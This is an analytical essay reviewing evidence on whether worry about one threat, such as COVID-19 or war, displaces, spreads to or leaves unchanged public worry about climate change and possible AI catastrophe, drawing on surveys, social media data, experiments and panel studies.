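When cases rose, people thought less about climate change and terrorism but did not worry less about either. Their worry about climate change rose slightly. Their worry about terrorism was flat in these estimates, though on the poster Sisco and colleagues had described it as rising too.

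The effects on older threats are small. If the logarithm is natural, an increase from 1 to 10,000 cases a day is about 9.2 units. Thinking about climate change would then fall by roughly a tenth of a point on the survey's scale, and worry about it would rise by about as much. Worry about the economy would rise by more than half a point. This is a fairly demanding test of the finite pool of worry hypothesis, because the pandemic added economic fear to the fear of illness, and neither seems to have reduced worry about the climate.

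The estimated trends over time fit the attention-only view less well. With case numbers held constant, worry about climate change and worry about terrorism each fell by about 0.001 points a day, while worry about the economy and jobs showed no significant trend. Over nine months, allowing for rounding, the decline adds up to between 0.1 and 0.4 points, which is probably more than the rise associated with case numbers. The season or a change in who answered the survey could explain the decline. But the pandemic may also have slowly reduced older worries, an effect that daily case numbers could miss because they do not measure how long people have been living through the pandemic.

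The American survey of April 2020 compared 5,059 people with one another. Those who were one point more worried about COVID-19 were on average 0.49 points more worried about climate change and 0.17 points more worried about the economy, after controls for party, ideology and other characteristics. Their worry about illegal immigration did not differ significantly. If one worry used up the capacity for others, people who were especially worried about the virus should have been less worried about other things. However, some people are more anxious by temperament, which could hide a limit within each person.

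The poster also reports that people whose worry about COVID-19 had increased tended to be more worried about climate change. This finding is more relevant to the question, but it compares a change in one worry with the level of another. These people could already have been more worried about climate change before their worry about COVID-19 increased.

In all three countries, people who were more worried about COVID-19 were also more supportive of climate policies such as a carbon tax and regulation of carbon dioxide. The link was strongest in the United States. Again, this compares different people, so it can't show that the pandemic raised anyone's support.

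The data from tweets and news articles measure only attention. In weeks when COVID-19 took up more of the tweets, climate change and terrorism took up less, while the economy and unemployment took up more. News articles followed the same pattern. Economic issues gained attention from a crisis that people connected with them, as the recession did in Zhu's study.

Sisco and colleagues concluded that there "may be" a finite pool of attention and that there is "limited evidence" for a finite pool of worry. This cautious wording seems right, given the small coefficients and the downward trend over time. Their results are strong evidence against a quick, large displacement of worry, but they don't rule out a slow one.

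### What people shared on Facebook and Twitter

The fall in attention looks much larger on social media than in the surveys. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analyzed every link that American users shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. They counted links whose title or summary contained "climate change" or "global warming" in any of 21 languages. Up to March 23, 2020, these made up 0.25% of all shared links on the median day. From March 24 to August 8, they made up 0.05%, a fall of 80%.

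Both the number and the share of climate links fell, so the result was not just a side effect of people posting more about the virus. Part of the fall may reflect an unusually busy starting period, which included worldwide school climate strikes and severe bushfires in Australia. Medians limit the influence of a few exceptional days but not of a busy season. Spisak and colleagues noted that people may also have shared fewer climate stories because journalists were writing fewer.

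Sharing recovered for a time in autumn 2020, during record wildfires, and the increase was largest in the western states. The country was recording more COVID-19 cases a day than in April, so the recovery is hard to explain if attention to the climate depended only on how much attention the pandemic took up. A vivid event nearby seems to have drawn some attention back to the climate.

Spisak and colleagues considered their data better than surveys in one respect, because people may tell an interviewer that they care about the climate just to make a good impression. That criticism is fair, but links posted on Facebook measure attention very well and hardly measure worry. A person can stop posting articles about climate change because her friends are ill and the subject seems out of place, and still be just as afraid of it.

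The Twitter studies by the political scientist Oleg Smirnov are a greater challenge to the attention-only view because they examine emotion. Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh published the first, *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022), which covers 2019 to 2021. When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, from day to day and from year to year, even though more people were using Twitter. The remaining climate tweets also expressed less fear and anger. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*, Smirnov and Hsieh saw this as support for the finite pool of worry.

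Smirnov returned to the question in *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), using nearly 24 million climate tweets from 2018 to 2022. The study measured emotion with three lexicons, lists of words matched to the feelings they usually express. It controlled for media coverage of the climate, hurricanes and wildfires, and political events such as the 2020 presidential election. Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions still declined when COVID-19 surged. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

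These results would be strong evidence for a finite pool of worry if the same people had written the tweets throughout, but a change in who was tweeting could produce the same pattern. Suppose ten people post about the climate in an ordinary week, four fearfully and six in a factual tone. During a surge, three of the fearful ones post about hospitals instead. The fearful share of climate tweets drops from 40% to 14%, even though nobody has become less afraid of climate change.

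The subject matter changed too. During the lockdowns of 2020, many people posted about cleaner air and falling emissions, which are more cheerful topics than most climate news. Controlling for the amount of media coverage would not remove this effect. The Twitter studies therefore show convincingly that people talked about the climate less and with less fear in public, but surveys are better evidence about worry. Even the 2025 study notes that survey research tends to support the finite pool of attention.

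### Whether lost attention becomes lost worry

The attention-only view assumes that people can ignore a danger for a long time without becoming less worried about it. Mrkva, Cole and Van Boven (2020) found experimental evidence against this in *Attention Increases Environmental Risk Perception*. They showed people pictures of environmental risks, such as smoggy skies for air pollution, and directed their attention toward some and away from others. They showed every picture for the same length of time, so that only attention differed.

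| Participants | What directed attention to a risk | Severity: attended vs. other risks | Fear, from 0 to 9: attended vs. other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 students | Pressing a special key whenever it appeared | Rated 4.37 vs. 4.09, from 0 to 6 | 5.41 vs. 4.87 |
| 85 online participants | Reporting whether its picture was upside down | Rated 4.08 vs. 3.78, from 0 to 6 | 4.21 vs. 3.65 |
| 128 students | A white rectangle that flashed where it was about to appear | Chosen as more severe 55% vs. 45% of the time | 5.21 vs. 4.97 |
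| 100 online participants | Watching for the letter X beside it | Chosen as more severe 61% vs. 39% of the time | 4.82 vs. 4.39 |

In all four experiments, people found the risks they had attended to more severe and more frightening. The third result is the most surprising, because the flash lasted 0.15 seconds and people had no reason to think it meant anything. Mrkva and colleagues proposed that attention makes a risk stand out, that standing out makes it more frightening, and that people judge frightening risks to be severe. Their statistical analysis fits that sequence, but they manipulated only attention, so the evidence for the later steps is correlational.

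Attention affected priority less reliably. In the first experiment, people picked one of ten risks for a letter to their representative in Congress. They chose the risk they had been searching for 17% of the time, and each of the others 9% of the time. People also gave attended risks a higher budget priority in the first two experiments, but not in the last two, where the attention manipulation was briefer.

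In August 2020 the researchers' university published an article applying these results to the pandemic (University of Colorado Boulder, 2020). It suggested that waning attention to climate change could have lasting effects, and one section was headed "When we look away, we stop caring". If that is right, limited attention eventually limits worry too. During a pandemic, people would first stop talking about climate change, and their worry would then fade because nothing renewed it.

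The experiments don't establish that much. They lasted minutes, and Mrkva and colleagues wrote that they would be surprised if a few seconds of attention had a substantial effect hours or days later, unless it led people to dwell on the risk. In the second experiment, they asked about fear again after several minutes of other questions, and the effect had shrunk. Participants also didn't rate their fear before seeing the pictures, so the gap between attended and ignored risks could come entirely from added fear of the attended ones. In that case, looking away from a danger would not reduce anyone's fear of it below its usual level.

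Surveys could also miss a fall in worry, because asking about a subject brings it back to mind. A person who hadn't thought about the climate for six months might report the same worry as before, although she had felt much less of it during that time. Asking people at random moments what is on their minds would avoid this problem, but it would mostly measure attention.

The pandemic studies may also have ended too early to detect a slow fall in worry. Suppose a woman rates her worry about the climate at 6, but the little attention she now gives it would sustain only a 4 in the long run. If the remaining gap shrinks by 2% each month, her worry will fall by about 0.2 points in six months and 0.8 points in two years. A small survey would probably detect only the second change.

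The surveys of worry ended early by that standard. Sisco and colleagues' city surveys ended in August 2020, about six months after the virus began spreading widely in Italy and the United States. The British survey by Evensen and colleagues ended in June 2020, and the Facebook data run to the end of 2020. Only the Twitter studies continue into 2021 and 2022, and their results could reflect a change in who was posting rather than a change in worry.

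The limited evidence on slow fading is mixed. In the city surveys, worry about climate change and terrorism fell gradually, as one would expect if neglect were wearing those worries down. But wildfires interrupted the neglect of climate change within months by drawing people's attention back to it, and the link between COVID-19 surges and calmer climate tweets weakened in the later years. If events revive a worry every summer, it may never have time to fade very far.

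Worry about AI catastrophe might fade more easily because it has no equivalent of a wildfire to revive it. Everyday use of AI might remind people of the danger, but they can ask a chatbot for a recipe without thinking about extinction.

Limited attention can also affect AI policy directly. Zhu noted that politicians, too, can attend to only a few issues at a time and often prefer to deal with one. A war could delay a law on AI safety for that reason alone. If only attention is limited, polls taken throughout a long war would show the same level of worry about AI catastrophe. If neglect gradually reduces worry, the polls would show a decline only after a year or two.

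## The view that worry spreads from one threat to another

Psychologists usually trace affect generalization, the idea that worry spreads from one threat to another, to experiments that Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky reported in their 1983 paper *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*.

### One death in a newspaper story

Tversky and Johnson (1981), in *Affect and the Perception of Risk*, gave a short early report of three of these studies. They told people that the research was about newspaper reporting and had them read a story about one person's death, for example from leukemia. The stories were graphic but contained almost no information about how common such deaths were. People who read them felt much more depressed than a control group that had not. Later, in a seemingly unrelated questionnaire, everyone estimated how many people die of various causes. Some causes were close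 to the subject of the story, such as lung and stomach cancer after the leukemia story, and others were unrelated, such as tornadoes and plane crashes.

One death is hardly evidence about a national death rate, so a careful reader would have given the same estimates as the control group. Tversky and Johnson thought that readers might instead raise their estimates for the cause in the story, for that cause and similar ones, or for every cause. In the first two studies, readers' estimates were about 40% higher than the control group's for all causes, regardless of how similar a cause was to the one in the story. Someone who would otherwise have guessed that tornadoes kill 100 people a year would guess about 140 after reading about leukemia.

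The third study added misfortunes that kill nobody, such as bankruptcy and divorce, and people's estimates for those rose too. Another group read a story about a character who has a run of bad luck, with no mention of death or danger. It had almost the same effect as the stories about deaths, so Tversky and Johnson concluded that a bad mood was enough to raise the estimates. The 1983 paper added a cheerful story, which lowered estimates by a comparable amount.

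The control group makes this better evidence of cause and effect than most of the climate surveys. But the 40% refers to estimates of how common something is, and a person can think divorce is common without worrying about it. A newspaper story also changes someone's mood for an hour or so, while a war or a recession lasts for months or years. The experiments don't show whether the effect would last that long.

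### Mood or association

Later authors often describe a different mechanism. Marasco and colleagues write that concern spreads through networks of associated ideas, so that one threat makes people more worried about *related* threats. Tversky and Johnson looked for a similar pattern and did not find it.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions about AI. If a bad mood is responsible, a war should raise worry about AI catastrophe about as much as it raises worry about tornadoes. If association is responsible, a war should raise worry about AI catastrophe mainly in people who connect war with AI, perhaps because they have read about autonomous weapons. The pandemic surveys by Sisco and colleagues fit association better, since worry about jobs rose with COVID-19 cases and worry about terrorism hardly changed.

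The kind of bad mood may also matter. In 2001 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and angry people judged them optimistically. A war that made people angry might then leave them no more worried about AI than before. Lu, Efendic and Feldman, in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's studies with 780 Americans. Chambers (2024) called the results mixed in a recommendation of their report, *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, so it would be unwise to rely much on the difference between fear and anger.

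Whichever mechanism is right, this view and the finite pool hypothesis make opposite predictions. When Ben, who is already at his limit, becomes more worried about money, his worries about climate change and AI should rise if worry spreads, rather than fall as the finite pool hypothesis requires.

Both could still be true of Anna, who is well below her limit. Her fear about money could make her more worried about everything until she reached her limit. After that, one worry could grow only if others shrank. Mild crises would then make people more worried about other threats, while severe ones would make them less worried about those threats.

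Worry does not spread in every experiment. In *Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat*, a study run during the pandemic, people who read a passage about terrorism saw COVID-19 as very slightly less threatening than a control group did, by 0.01 on the study's scale. The passage dismissed COVID-19 as a prominent threat, which could explain the difference. A second passage, about COVID-19 itself, did not change how threatening people found the virus, perhaps because they were already so worried about it.

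### Crises that came with more climate worry

The largest body of evidence outside the laboratory that worry spreads comes from studies of climate worry across Europe by Ádám Stefkovics, a Hungarian survey researcher, and several colleagues. *Fear of COVID-19 reinforces climate change beliefs* (Stefkovics and Hortay, 2022) used an autumn 2020 survey of the 27 European Union countries and the United Kingdom. People who were very worried about COVID-19 were also more concerned about climate change, more aware of it and more likely to expect harm from it. The link was stronger among less educated people. Climate concern was also greater in countries whose governments had imposed stricter pandemic measures.

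In *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues (2024) examined how climate concern changed over time in the same 28 countries. Concern rose strongly between 2016 and 2021 and slightly between 2020 and 2021, especially where it had been low. Greater fear of COVID-19 was again associated with more worry about the climate. Stefkovics and colleagues concluded that this fear reinforces climate concern, contrary to the finite pool of worry hypothesis.

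Average climate concern did not fall during a frightening pandemic, which counts against displacement. But the upward trend alone is poor evidence for spreading, because most of the rise could have come before the pandemic, for instance when school climate strikes spread across Europe in 2018 and 2019. The main evidence for spreading is therefore the correlation between the two fears.

*Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) found a similar result. It compared surveys of the EU's 27 member states from January 2022, just before the Russian invasion, and from the following autumn. Fear of climate change rose in 19 countries, stayed the same in eight and fell in none. However, Europe had what was then its hottest summer on record between the two surveys, which could by itself explain the rise. The rise was also slightly smaller in countries closer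 to the fighting, where one would expect it to be largest if fear of the war had spread to the climate.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek studied Ukrainians living through the war. In September and October 2023, interviewers telephoned 2,014 of them and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how much the war had affected their lives, and to say how worried they were about suffering bad weather related to climate change in the next three years.

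| Effect of the war on the person's life | Number of people | Highly worried about climate-related weather |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively low (0–5) | 444 | 44% |
| Significant (6–9) | 518 | 40% |
| Critical (10) | 1,052 | 56% |

After adjusting for age, sex and region, Błaszczyk and Dyczek found that people in the critical group had 2.35 times the least affected group's odds of high rather than low worry. They confuse odds with probability when they describe these people as 2.353 times more likely to be highly worried. The actual shares who were highly worried were 56% and 44%.

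They suggest that severe trauma destroys people's basic assumption that the world is safe, which makes other disasters easier to imagine. They also think that worry about one threat might displace worry about others in milder or shorter crises, but spread to them in severe or long ones. If worry had a hard limit, one would expect the opposite, since people whose lives the war had changed completely should have had the least capacity left to worry about the weather.

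A simpler explanation is that some people give high scores to any question about trouble. The difference appears only among people who chose the highest score for the war, and the middle group was, if anything, slightly less worried about the weather than the least affected group. Błaszczyk and Dyczek acknowledge that a single survey cannot establish cause and that they have no measurements from before the war. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflict.

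### People who worry about everything

The main objection to all these correlations is that people who worry a lot tend to worry about everything. Suppose that before the pandemic Clara, an anxious person, rated her worry about climate change at 8, and David, a calm one, rated his at 3. Worry about COVID-19 then displaced one point of climate worry in each of them, leaving Clara at 7 and David at 2. Clara rated her worry about the virus at 9, and David rated his at 4. A pollster who surveyed them only then would find that the person who feared the virus more also feared climate change more, and might wrongly conclude that worry had spread from one threat to the other.

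Plenty of evidence suggests that such temperaments exist. *Pandemic personality*, a study covering several countries, found that more neurotic people saw COVID-19 as a greater threat to their health, finances and social lives. *Worry About COVID-19 and Other Extreme Events Amongst Educators in Australia* reports positive correlations among worries about pandemics, bushfires, extreme weather and incidents such as a death or suicide. Vercammen, Oswald and Lawrance (2023) surveyed 539 young UK residents for *Psycho-social factors associated with climate distress, hope and behavioural intentions* and concluded that mental health may affect how vulnerable people are to distress about climate change.

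The objection would still apply to studies of changes in worry, because anxious people may react more strongly to a crisis. *Tendency to Worry and Fear of Mental Health during Italy's COVID-19 Lockdown* describes students who had filled in questionnaires before the outbreak. During the lockdown, those already prone to worry became more afraid of their own anxiety symptoms than the others did. The students' general tendency to worry did not change significantly on average, although one might expect it to rise if fear of the virus had spread to everything else.

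Temperament probably does not explain all of the correlation, though. Among the Australian educators, worries about bushfires and extreme weather had a correlation of 0.52, while correlations between the other pairs of worries ranged from 0.30 to 0.42. Among the young UK residents, the 10% with high climate distress worried about what climate change would do to their own future more often than they worried about money, careers, relationships or politics. These patterns would be hard to explain if people differed only in how much they worry in general. *Measuring young individuals’ responses to climate change* also notes that some studies found practically no correlation between climate anxiety and general anxiety.

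Regnoli, Parola and colleagues (2026), in *Envisioning the Future in Times of Global Uncertainty*, grouped 800 Italian university students by their anxiety about climate change, war, money and their own future. All four anxieties were positively correlated, but only 15% of the students scored highest on all of them and 11% lowest on all of them. Another 25% worried mostly about climate change and war, and 20% mostly about money and their future. The remaining 30% worried moderately about climate change and war, and relatively little about money or their future. Many people therefore have particular worries as well as a general level of worry. The students volunteered through their lecturers, so these percentages may not hold for other young Italians.

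People who worry about one threat could also worry about a related one because the first worry causes the second (affect generalization), or because the same values or news sources produce both. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish these explanations, however many countries it covers.

### Predators and prey

Marasco and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by following worries over time. They argue that displacement and spreading both happen, sometimes between the same two worries at once. To model this, they adapted the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe how species affect each other's numbers. For example, an increase in rabbits lets the fox population grow, which in turn reduces the number of rabbits. Similarly, worry about the environment might increase worry about the economy, which in turn might reduce worry about the environment.

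Any two worries, A and B, can then have one of six relationships.

| Relationship | More of A means | More of B means | View it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure competition | Less B | Less A | Finite pool in both directions |
| Predator–prey (A is the predator) | Less B | More A | Finite pool from A to B, spreading from B to A |
| Mutualism | More B | More A | Spreading in both directions |
| Amensalism | Less B | No change in A | Finite pool from A to B |
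| Commensalism | More B | No change in A | Spreading from A to B |
| Neutralism | No change in B | No change in A | Neither |

The data came from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, and covered 31 countries from 2012 to 2019. Each round included interviews with about 1,000 people per country, who named up to two issues as the most important facing them personally. The researchers grouped the answers into the economy, safety, immigration, social issues and the environment, and put "other", "none" and "don't know" into a residual category.

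If $P_i$ is the share of answers in category $i$, their equation is

$$\frac{dP_i}{dt} = g_i\,P_i(1-P_i) \;-\; \sum_{h\ne i} g_h\,P_h\,P_i.$$

The left side is how fast the share is changing. The first term on the right is the category's own growth, at a rate $g_i$, which slows as the share approaches 100%. The sum is what the category loses to the others. When $g_h$ is positive, category $h$ takes share from category $i$, and when $g_h$ is negative, category $h$ gives up share to category $i$. Marasco and colleagues fitted smooth curves to each country's results, calculated the $g$ values from them, and classified each pair of worries by the signs of its two $g$ values.

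On average, about 36% of the relationships were predator–prey. The effect of economic worry on environmental worry fitted the finite pool hypothesis 60.6% of the time, while the effect of environmental worry on economic worry fitted the view that worry spreads 61.7% of the time. Marasco and colleagues suggested that people understand that environmental damage costs money, but set the environment aside when money is the problem. The pyramid they built from these results has the economy at the base, with personal safety just above it, and the environment at the top, with immigration and social issues just below it.

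In these results, $g$ is the growth rate of a category's share relative to the residual category, so its sign shows only whether a worry was gaining or losing ground against "other", "none" and "don't know". That is much less than the ecological language suggests. The equation follows from this definition by algebra, so it would also hold for the market shares of soap brands, whether or not any brand affected another. A good fit is therefore no evidence that worries interact.

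Suppose the economy's share falls from 50% to 45% in a year, the environment's rises from 10% to 12%, and the residual category stays at 10%. The two $g$ values have opposite signs, so the pair counts as predator–prey, with the economy as the predator in Marasco and colleagues' classification. The result counts as evidence that more economic worry pushes environmental worry down, even though economic worry fell. If both shares had risen because fewer people answered "none", the pair would have counted as pure competition, although we would expect two worries to rise together if worry spreads.

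The directions also appear to be reversed. In the equation, the effect of one worry on another depends on the $g$ of the worry causing the effect, but the classification uses the $g$ of the worry being affected. This explains why Marasco and colleagues report the same 61.7% for the environment's effect on the economy and for the effect of *all* other worries on the economy. That figure is how often worry about the economy was losing ground, and 60.6% is how often worry about the environment was gaining ground. Both are unsurprising in years when Europe was recovering from a debt crisis and climate protests were growing.

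The pyramid therefore ranks the five worries by how often the others pushed each one down. Applying the equation consistently would make the environment the worry that most often pushed the others down, and would reverse the pyramid's order. The 36% is also hard to interpret, because half of the pairs would count as predator–prey if coin tosses decided the signs.

National percentages analyzed in this way cannot show a one-way effect, and they give little support to the claim that nearby threats displace distant ones. A one-way effect is still worth testing for, because fear of losing a job could well displace worry about the climate even while worry about the climate makes people more anxious about the economy.

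### Where AI catastrophe would sit

Eurobarometer's list of answers did not include AI, so any place for AI catastrophe in the pyramid is an inference. If one ignores the calculation but keeps the idea that immediate, personal worries push out distant ones, AI catastrophe probably belongs at the top, above the environment, because Europeans have lived through floods and heat waves. Losing a job to AI would belong at the base with other economic worries. People could then become much more worried about losing their jobs to AI while a recession pushed AI catastrophe out of their minds.

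If worry spreads by association, the outcome may differ, because it depends on which threats people connect with AI catastrophe. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared how American voters and AI experts judged 18 scenarios of large-scale harm from AI. Voters rated existential risks as more likely than the experts did. Voters' likelihood ratings for catastrophic risks also clustered with their ratings for geopolitical risks and a financial meltdown, while the experts' ratings showed few distinct clusters. If many voters connect AI catastrophe with war and financial collapse, either event might make them more worried about AI catastrophe.

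This evidence is only suggestive, because the study measured how likely people thought the scenarios were, and AI was the cause in all of them. Someone who distrusts AI would rate both an AI-driven financial crash and an AI catastrophe as likely, even if they saw no connection between AI and an ordinary bank failure. Still, a war in which autonomous weapons were prominent would be unlikely to displace fear of AI, because news of the war would keep reminding people of AI.

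## Whether the same person's worry falls when another worry rises

The finite pool of worry hypothesis is about how one person's worries change over time, so a survey that questions people only once cannot test it directly. A repeated cross-section, which asks a new sample the same questions each time, can show only whether the average changed. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* (2022), a research note on people's priorities, said it was unknown whether issues compete with each other at the individual level.

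Researchers can test whether one worry falls when another rises by using a panel survey, which records each person's worries before and after a crisis. They can also run an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the participants read a frightening text, and then measure everyone's other worries. The experiment doesn't require following anyone over time, because random assignment makes the two halves alike on average at the start.

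### Average worry and the link between two worries

Suppose a panel survey asks people about an old threat, such as climate change, and a new one, such as a virus. Let $\Delta O_i$ be the change in person $i$'s worry about the old threat between the two dates, and $\Delta N_i$ the change in their worry about the new one. The test is a regression of the first change on the second:

$$\Delta O_i = a + b\,\Delta N_i + e_i$$

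The slope $b$ is the average change in the old worry that goes with each one-point rise in the new worry. The constant $a$ is the expected change in the old worry for someone whose new worry stayed the same, and $e_i$ is everything else that affected that person's old worry.

If the slope $b$ is negative, worry about the climate fell most among the people whose fear of the virus rose most, as the finite pool of worry predicts. A slope of zero means the two changes were unrelated, which fits the view that only attention is limited. A positive slope means the two worries rose together, as expected if worry spreads. The test compares Clara, the anxious person who gives everything a high score, with her own earlier answers, so her usual level of worry cancels out.

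Many studies use an easier test and ask only whether average worry about the old threat fell. Averaging both sides of the equation shows why this is weaker. The average change in the old worry equals $a$ plus $b$ times the average change in the new one, so it mixes displacement with everything else that happened between the surveys. Here are two imaginary towns with four people each:

| Change in worry about the virus | Change in climate worry, town A | Change in climate worry, town B |
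|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| +2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| +4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| +6 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| **Average: +3** | **0** | **−0.5** |
| **Slope $b$** | **−0.5** | **0** |

In town A, each point of fear of the virus reduced a person's climate worry by half a point, but a heat wave had raised everyone's climate worry by 1.5 points, so the average didn't change. In town B, the average fell, but people who feared the virus more didn't lose more climate worry than the others. A researcher who looked only at averages would probably miss the displacement in town A and wrongly infer it in town B.

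The slope can also be misleading. If a crisis lowers everyone's climate worry by the same amount, however frightened each person is, $b$ will be zero even though the crisis caused the fall. And if some people are in a gloomy mood on the day of the second survey, both of their ratings will go up, which biases the slope upward. An experiment avoids both problems because it frightens people chosen at random and compares them with a control group.

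Even if worry has a hard limit, the slope could be small, because most people may be well below that limit, as Anna was. If one person in ten is at the limit, and each extra point of new worry lowers each of that person's five older worries by 0.2 points, the slope for any one older worry will be about −0.02 across the whole sample.

### Britain before and during the first lockdown

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people across the United Kingdom in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, about three months into a strict lockdown.

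Respondents rated how serious climate change was in four respects, and three of the ratings did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in ten moving down a point. Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans was slightly *higher* in 2020 on four of five questions and did not change significantly on the fifth. Asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the UK's future, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

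Attention to climate change fell much further. Evensen and colleagues also collected almost 124 million tweets posted from the UK. From March 2019 to February 2020, 0.145% of them contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, only 0.064% did, a fall of more than half. In that later period, 1.5% contained "covid".

Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the studies of the 2008 crisis. They added that their findings do not refute the existence of a finite pool.

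This caution is justified because their main test was about averages. They compared each person's answers in 2020 with the same person's answers in 2019, which makes small changes easier to detect, but then tested only whether the average change differed from zero. They reported no comparison between people who feared the virus a great deal and people who feared it little. Britain could therefore have been like town A, with something else hiding the displacement.

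### Panels that compare one change with another

The study closest to the full test is *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022). It used a Norwegian panel in which 7,998 people answered the question "How worried are you about climate change?" in January 2020 and again in January 2021. In the second survey, 2,065 of them also said how much they agreed that they worried about catching the coronavirus, and about someone in their family catching it.

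Respondents reported their worry about infection only once, in January 2021. COVID-19 had not reached Norway at the time of the first survey, the year before, so few people can have been worried about catching it then. A person's level of worry in January 2021 is therefore roughly the change in their worry since the first survey.

Average worry about climate change fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, counting everyone who answered in each year, even if they took part only once. But climate worry did not fall more among people who worried more about infection. The correlation between worry about a family member's infection and the change in climate worry was 0.029, which is well within what chance could produce. With 2,065 people, the true correlation is probably within about 0.07 of zero. If so, worry about infection accounts for at most about half a percent of the variation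 in how people's climate worry changed.

The pattern by age is also evidence against displacement. The fall occurred only among people born before 1980. Younger Norwegians showed no significant change, although they were at least as worried about the virus as most of the older groups.

Gregersen and colleagues considered the reverse possibility, that people who were already very worried about the climate had little capacity left to worry about the pandemic. In that case, the people most worried about climate change should have worried less about infection. They worried slightly more, with correlations of about 0.2, though differences in temperament could hide a small effect like this.

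A defender of the hypothesis can fairly object that infection was the wrong worry to measure. Norway had few cases and deaths, and most people were not very afraid of catching the virus. By January 2021 they may also have grown used to the threat. Fear for her business or her children's schooling could have made someone worry less about climate change even if she was not afraid of infection.

A Spanish panel partly answers this objection. Drews, Savin and colleagues (2022), in *Climate concern and policy acceptance before and after COVID-19*, surveyed 1,172 people before and after the first wave of the pandemic. Average climate concern fell in Spain too, but bad experiences with health or money did not explain whose concern had changed. People who had lost their jobs did become less willing to accept some climate policies, although acceptance of most of these policies rose across the whole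 sample.

Sommer, Konc and Drews (2026), in *How resilient is public support for carbon pricing?*, found something similar in three German surveys between 2019 and 2022. Support for carbon pricing was very persistent, but it fell among people with high energy costs. People who are short of money have a plain reason to oppose a policy that raises prices, so a limit on worry isn't needed to explain either result.

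The strongest panel evidence for a fall concerns the priority people give an issue rather than how much they worry about it. *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) used the British Election Study, a large internet panel, to compare the same people in November 2019 and June 2020. They placed themselves on a scale from 0 (full priority for economic growth) to 10 (full priority for the environment). The average answer moved 0.255 points toward growth, and the share who named the climate or the environment as the most important issue fell by 0.8 percentage points.

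Beiser-McGrath reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Evensen and colleagues, although both studied the same country in the same month and got similar numbers. A fall of 0.255 on a scale from 0 to 10 is about 2.5% of the scale's range. The fall of 0.10 in perceived seriousness for one's family, on a scale from 1 to 5, is also 2.5% of the range, and the Norwegian fall is a little over 2%. The British researchers disagree mostly about which question matters and whether a change of this size deserves attention.

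The statistical model in the British Election Study analysis controls for everything about a person that stays the same over time. But its main explanatory variable is whether the answer came from before or after the outbreak, which is the same for everyone. The main result is therefore another average change, though a very precisely measured one.

Beiser-McGrath also split the sample by what had happened to people's finances, which comes closer to estimating a slope. People who were not concerned about meeting their living costs before the pandemic but became highly concerned moved strongly toward growth, as expected if one worry displaces another within individuals. But people who had already been concerned also moved toward growth, whether or not their concern later eased, and people who were unemployed at both dates moved toward the environment. The share naming the climate or the environment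 as the most important issue fell by similar amounts in all the groups defined by living costs.

In their survey of wartime Ukraine, Błaszczyk and Dyczek asked people how much the war had changed their lives, which in effect had each person report a change. But they did not follow the same people over time, so they have no measure of how each person's climate worry changed, which the test also requires.

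Błaszczyk and Dyczek also chose not to control for income or for whether people had fled their homes, because the war could have affected both. That makes sense for estimating the war's total effect, but it leaves open a simple explanation for the result. A family living in a damaged house with unreliable heating has more to fear from a storm than it had before the war, so it could worry more about the weather even if fear never spread from one threat to another.

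### Raising one worry and measuring the others

The clearest causal evidence comes from a natural experiment in Germany. On the evening of March 18, 2020, Chancellor Angela Merkel said on television that the country faced its greatest challenge since the Second World War. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly household survey, was partway through that year's interviews. *Moral Bandwidth and Environmental Concerns in the Time of COVID* (Berazneva, Graeber and colleagues, 2023) compares people interviewed in the 20 days before the speech with those interviewed in the 20 days after, about 7,700 in all.

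They measured each change in standard deviations, adjusting for trends before and after the speech and for the switch from home visits to telephone interviews.

| Worry about | Change after the speech | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The economy in general | +0.180 | Yes |
| One's own economic situation | +0.183 | Yes |
| One's own health | +0.070 | No |
| Climate change | +0.070 | Yes |
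| Environmental protection | +0.061 | Only at the 10% level |
| Immigration | +0.047 | No |
| Social cohesion | +0.008 | No |
| Peace | +0.003 | No |

None of the eight worries fell. Economic worry rose, as expected, and worry about climate change rose a little over a third as much. The 95% confidence interval for climate change runs from about 0.01 to 0.13, so a fall is unlikely.

Although the survey is a panel, this analysis compares different people who happened to be interviewed earlier or later, rather than following the same people over time. The two groups were similar in age, education and other characteristics that the speech could not have changed, so this is less of a problem than it would be in an ordinary survey. The result covers only the first weeks of the crisis, and the increase in climate worry faded with time.

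Berazneva and colleagues point out that their result is still compatible with a finite pool of worry if people rank their concerns and the climate ranks high, because a crisis would push out lower-ranking concerns first. But the survey also covered immigration, social cohesion and peace, and worry about these did not fall either. A defender can always suppose that the displaced worries were ones the survey left out, but then no survey could test the hypothesis.

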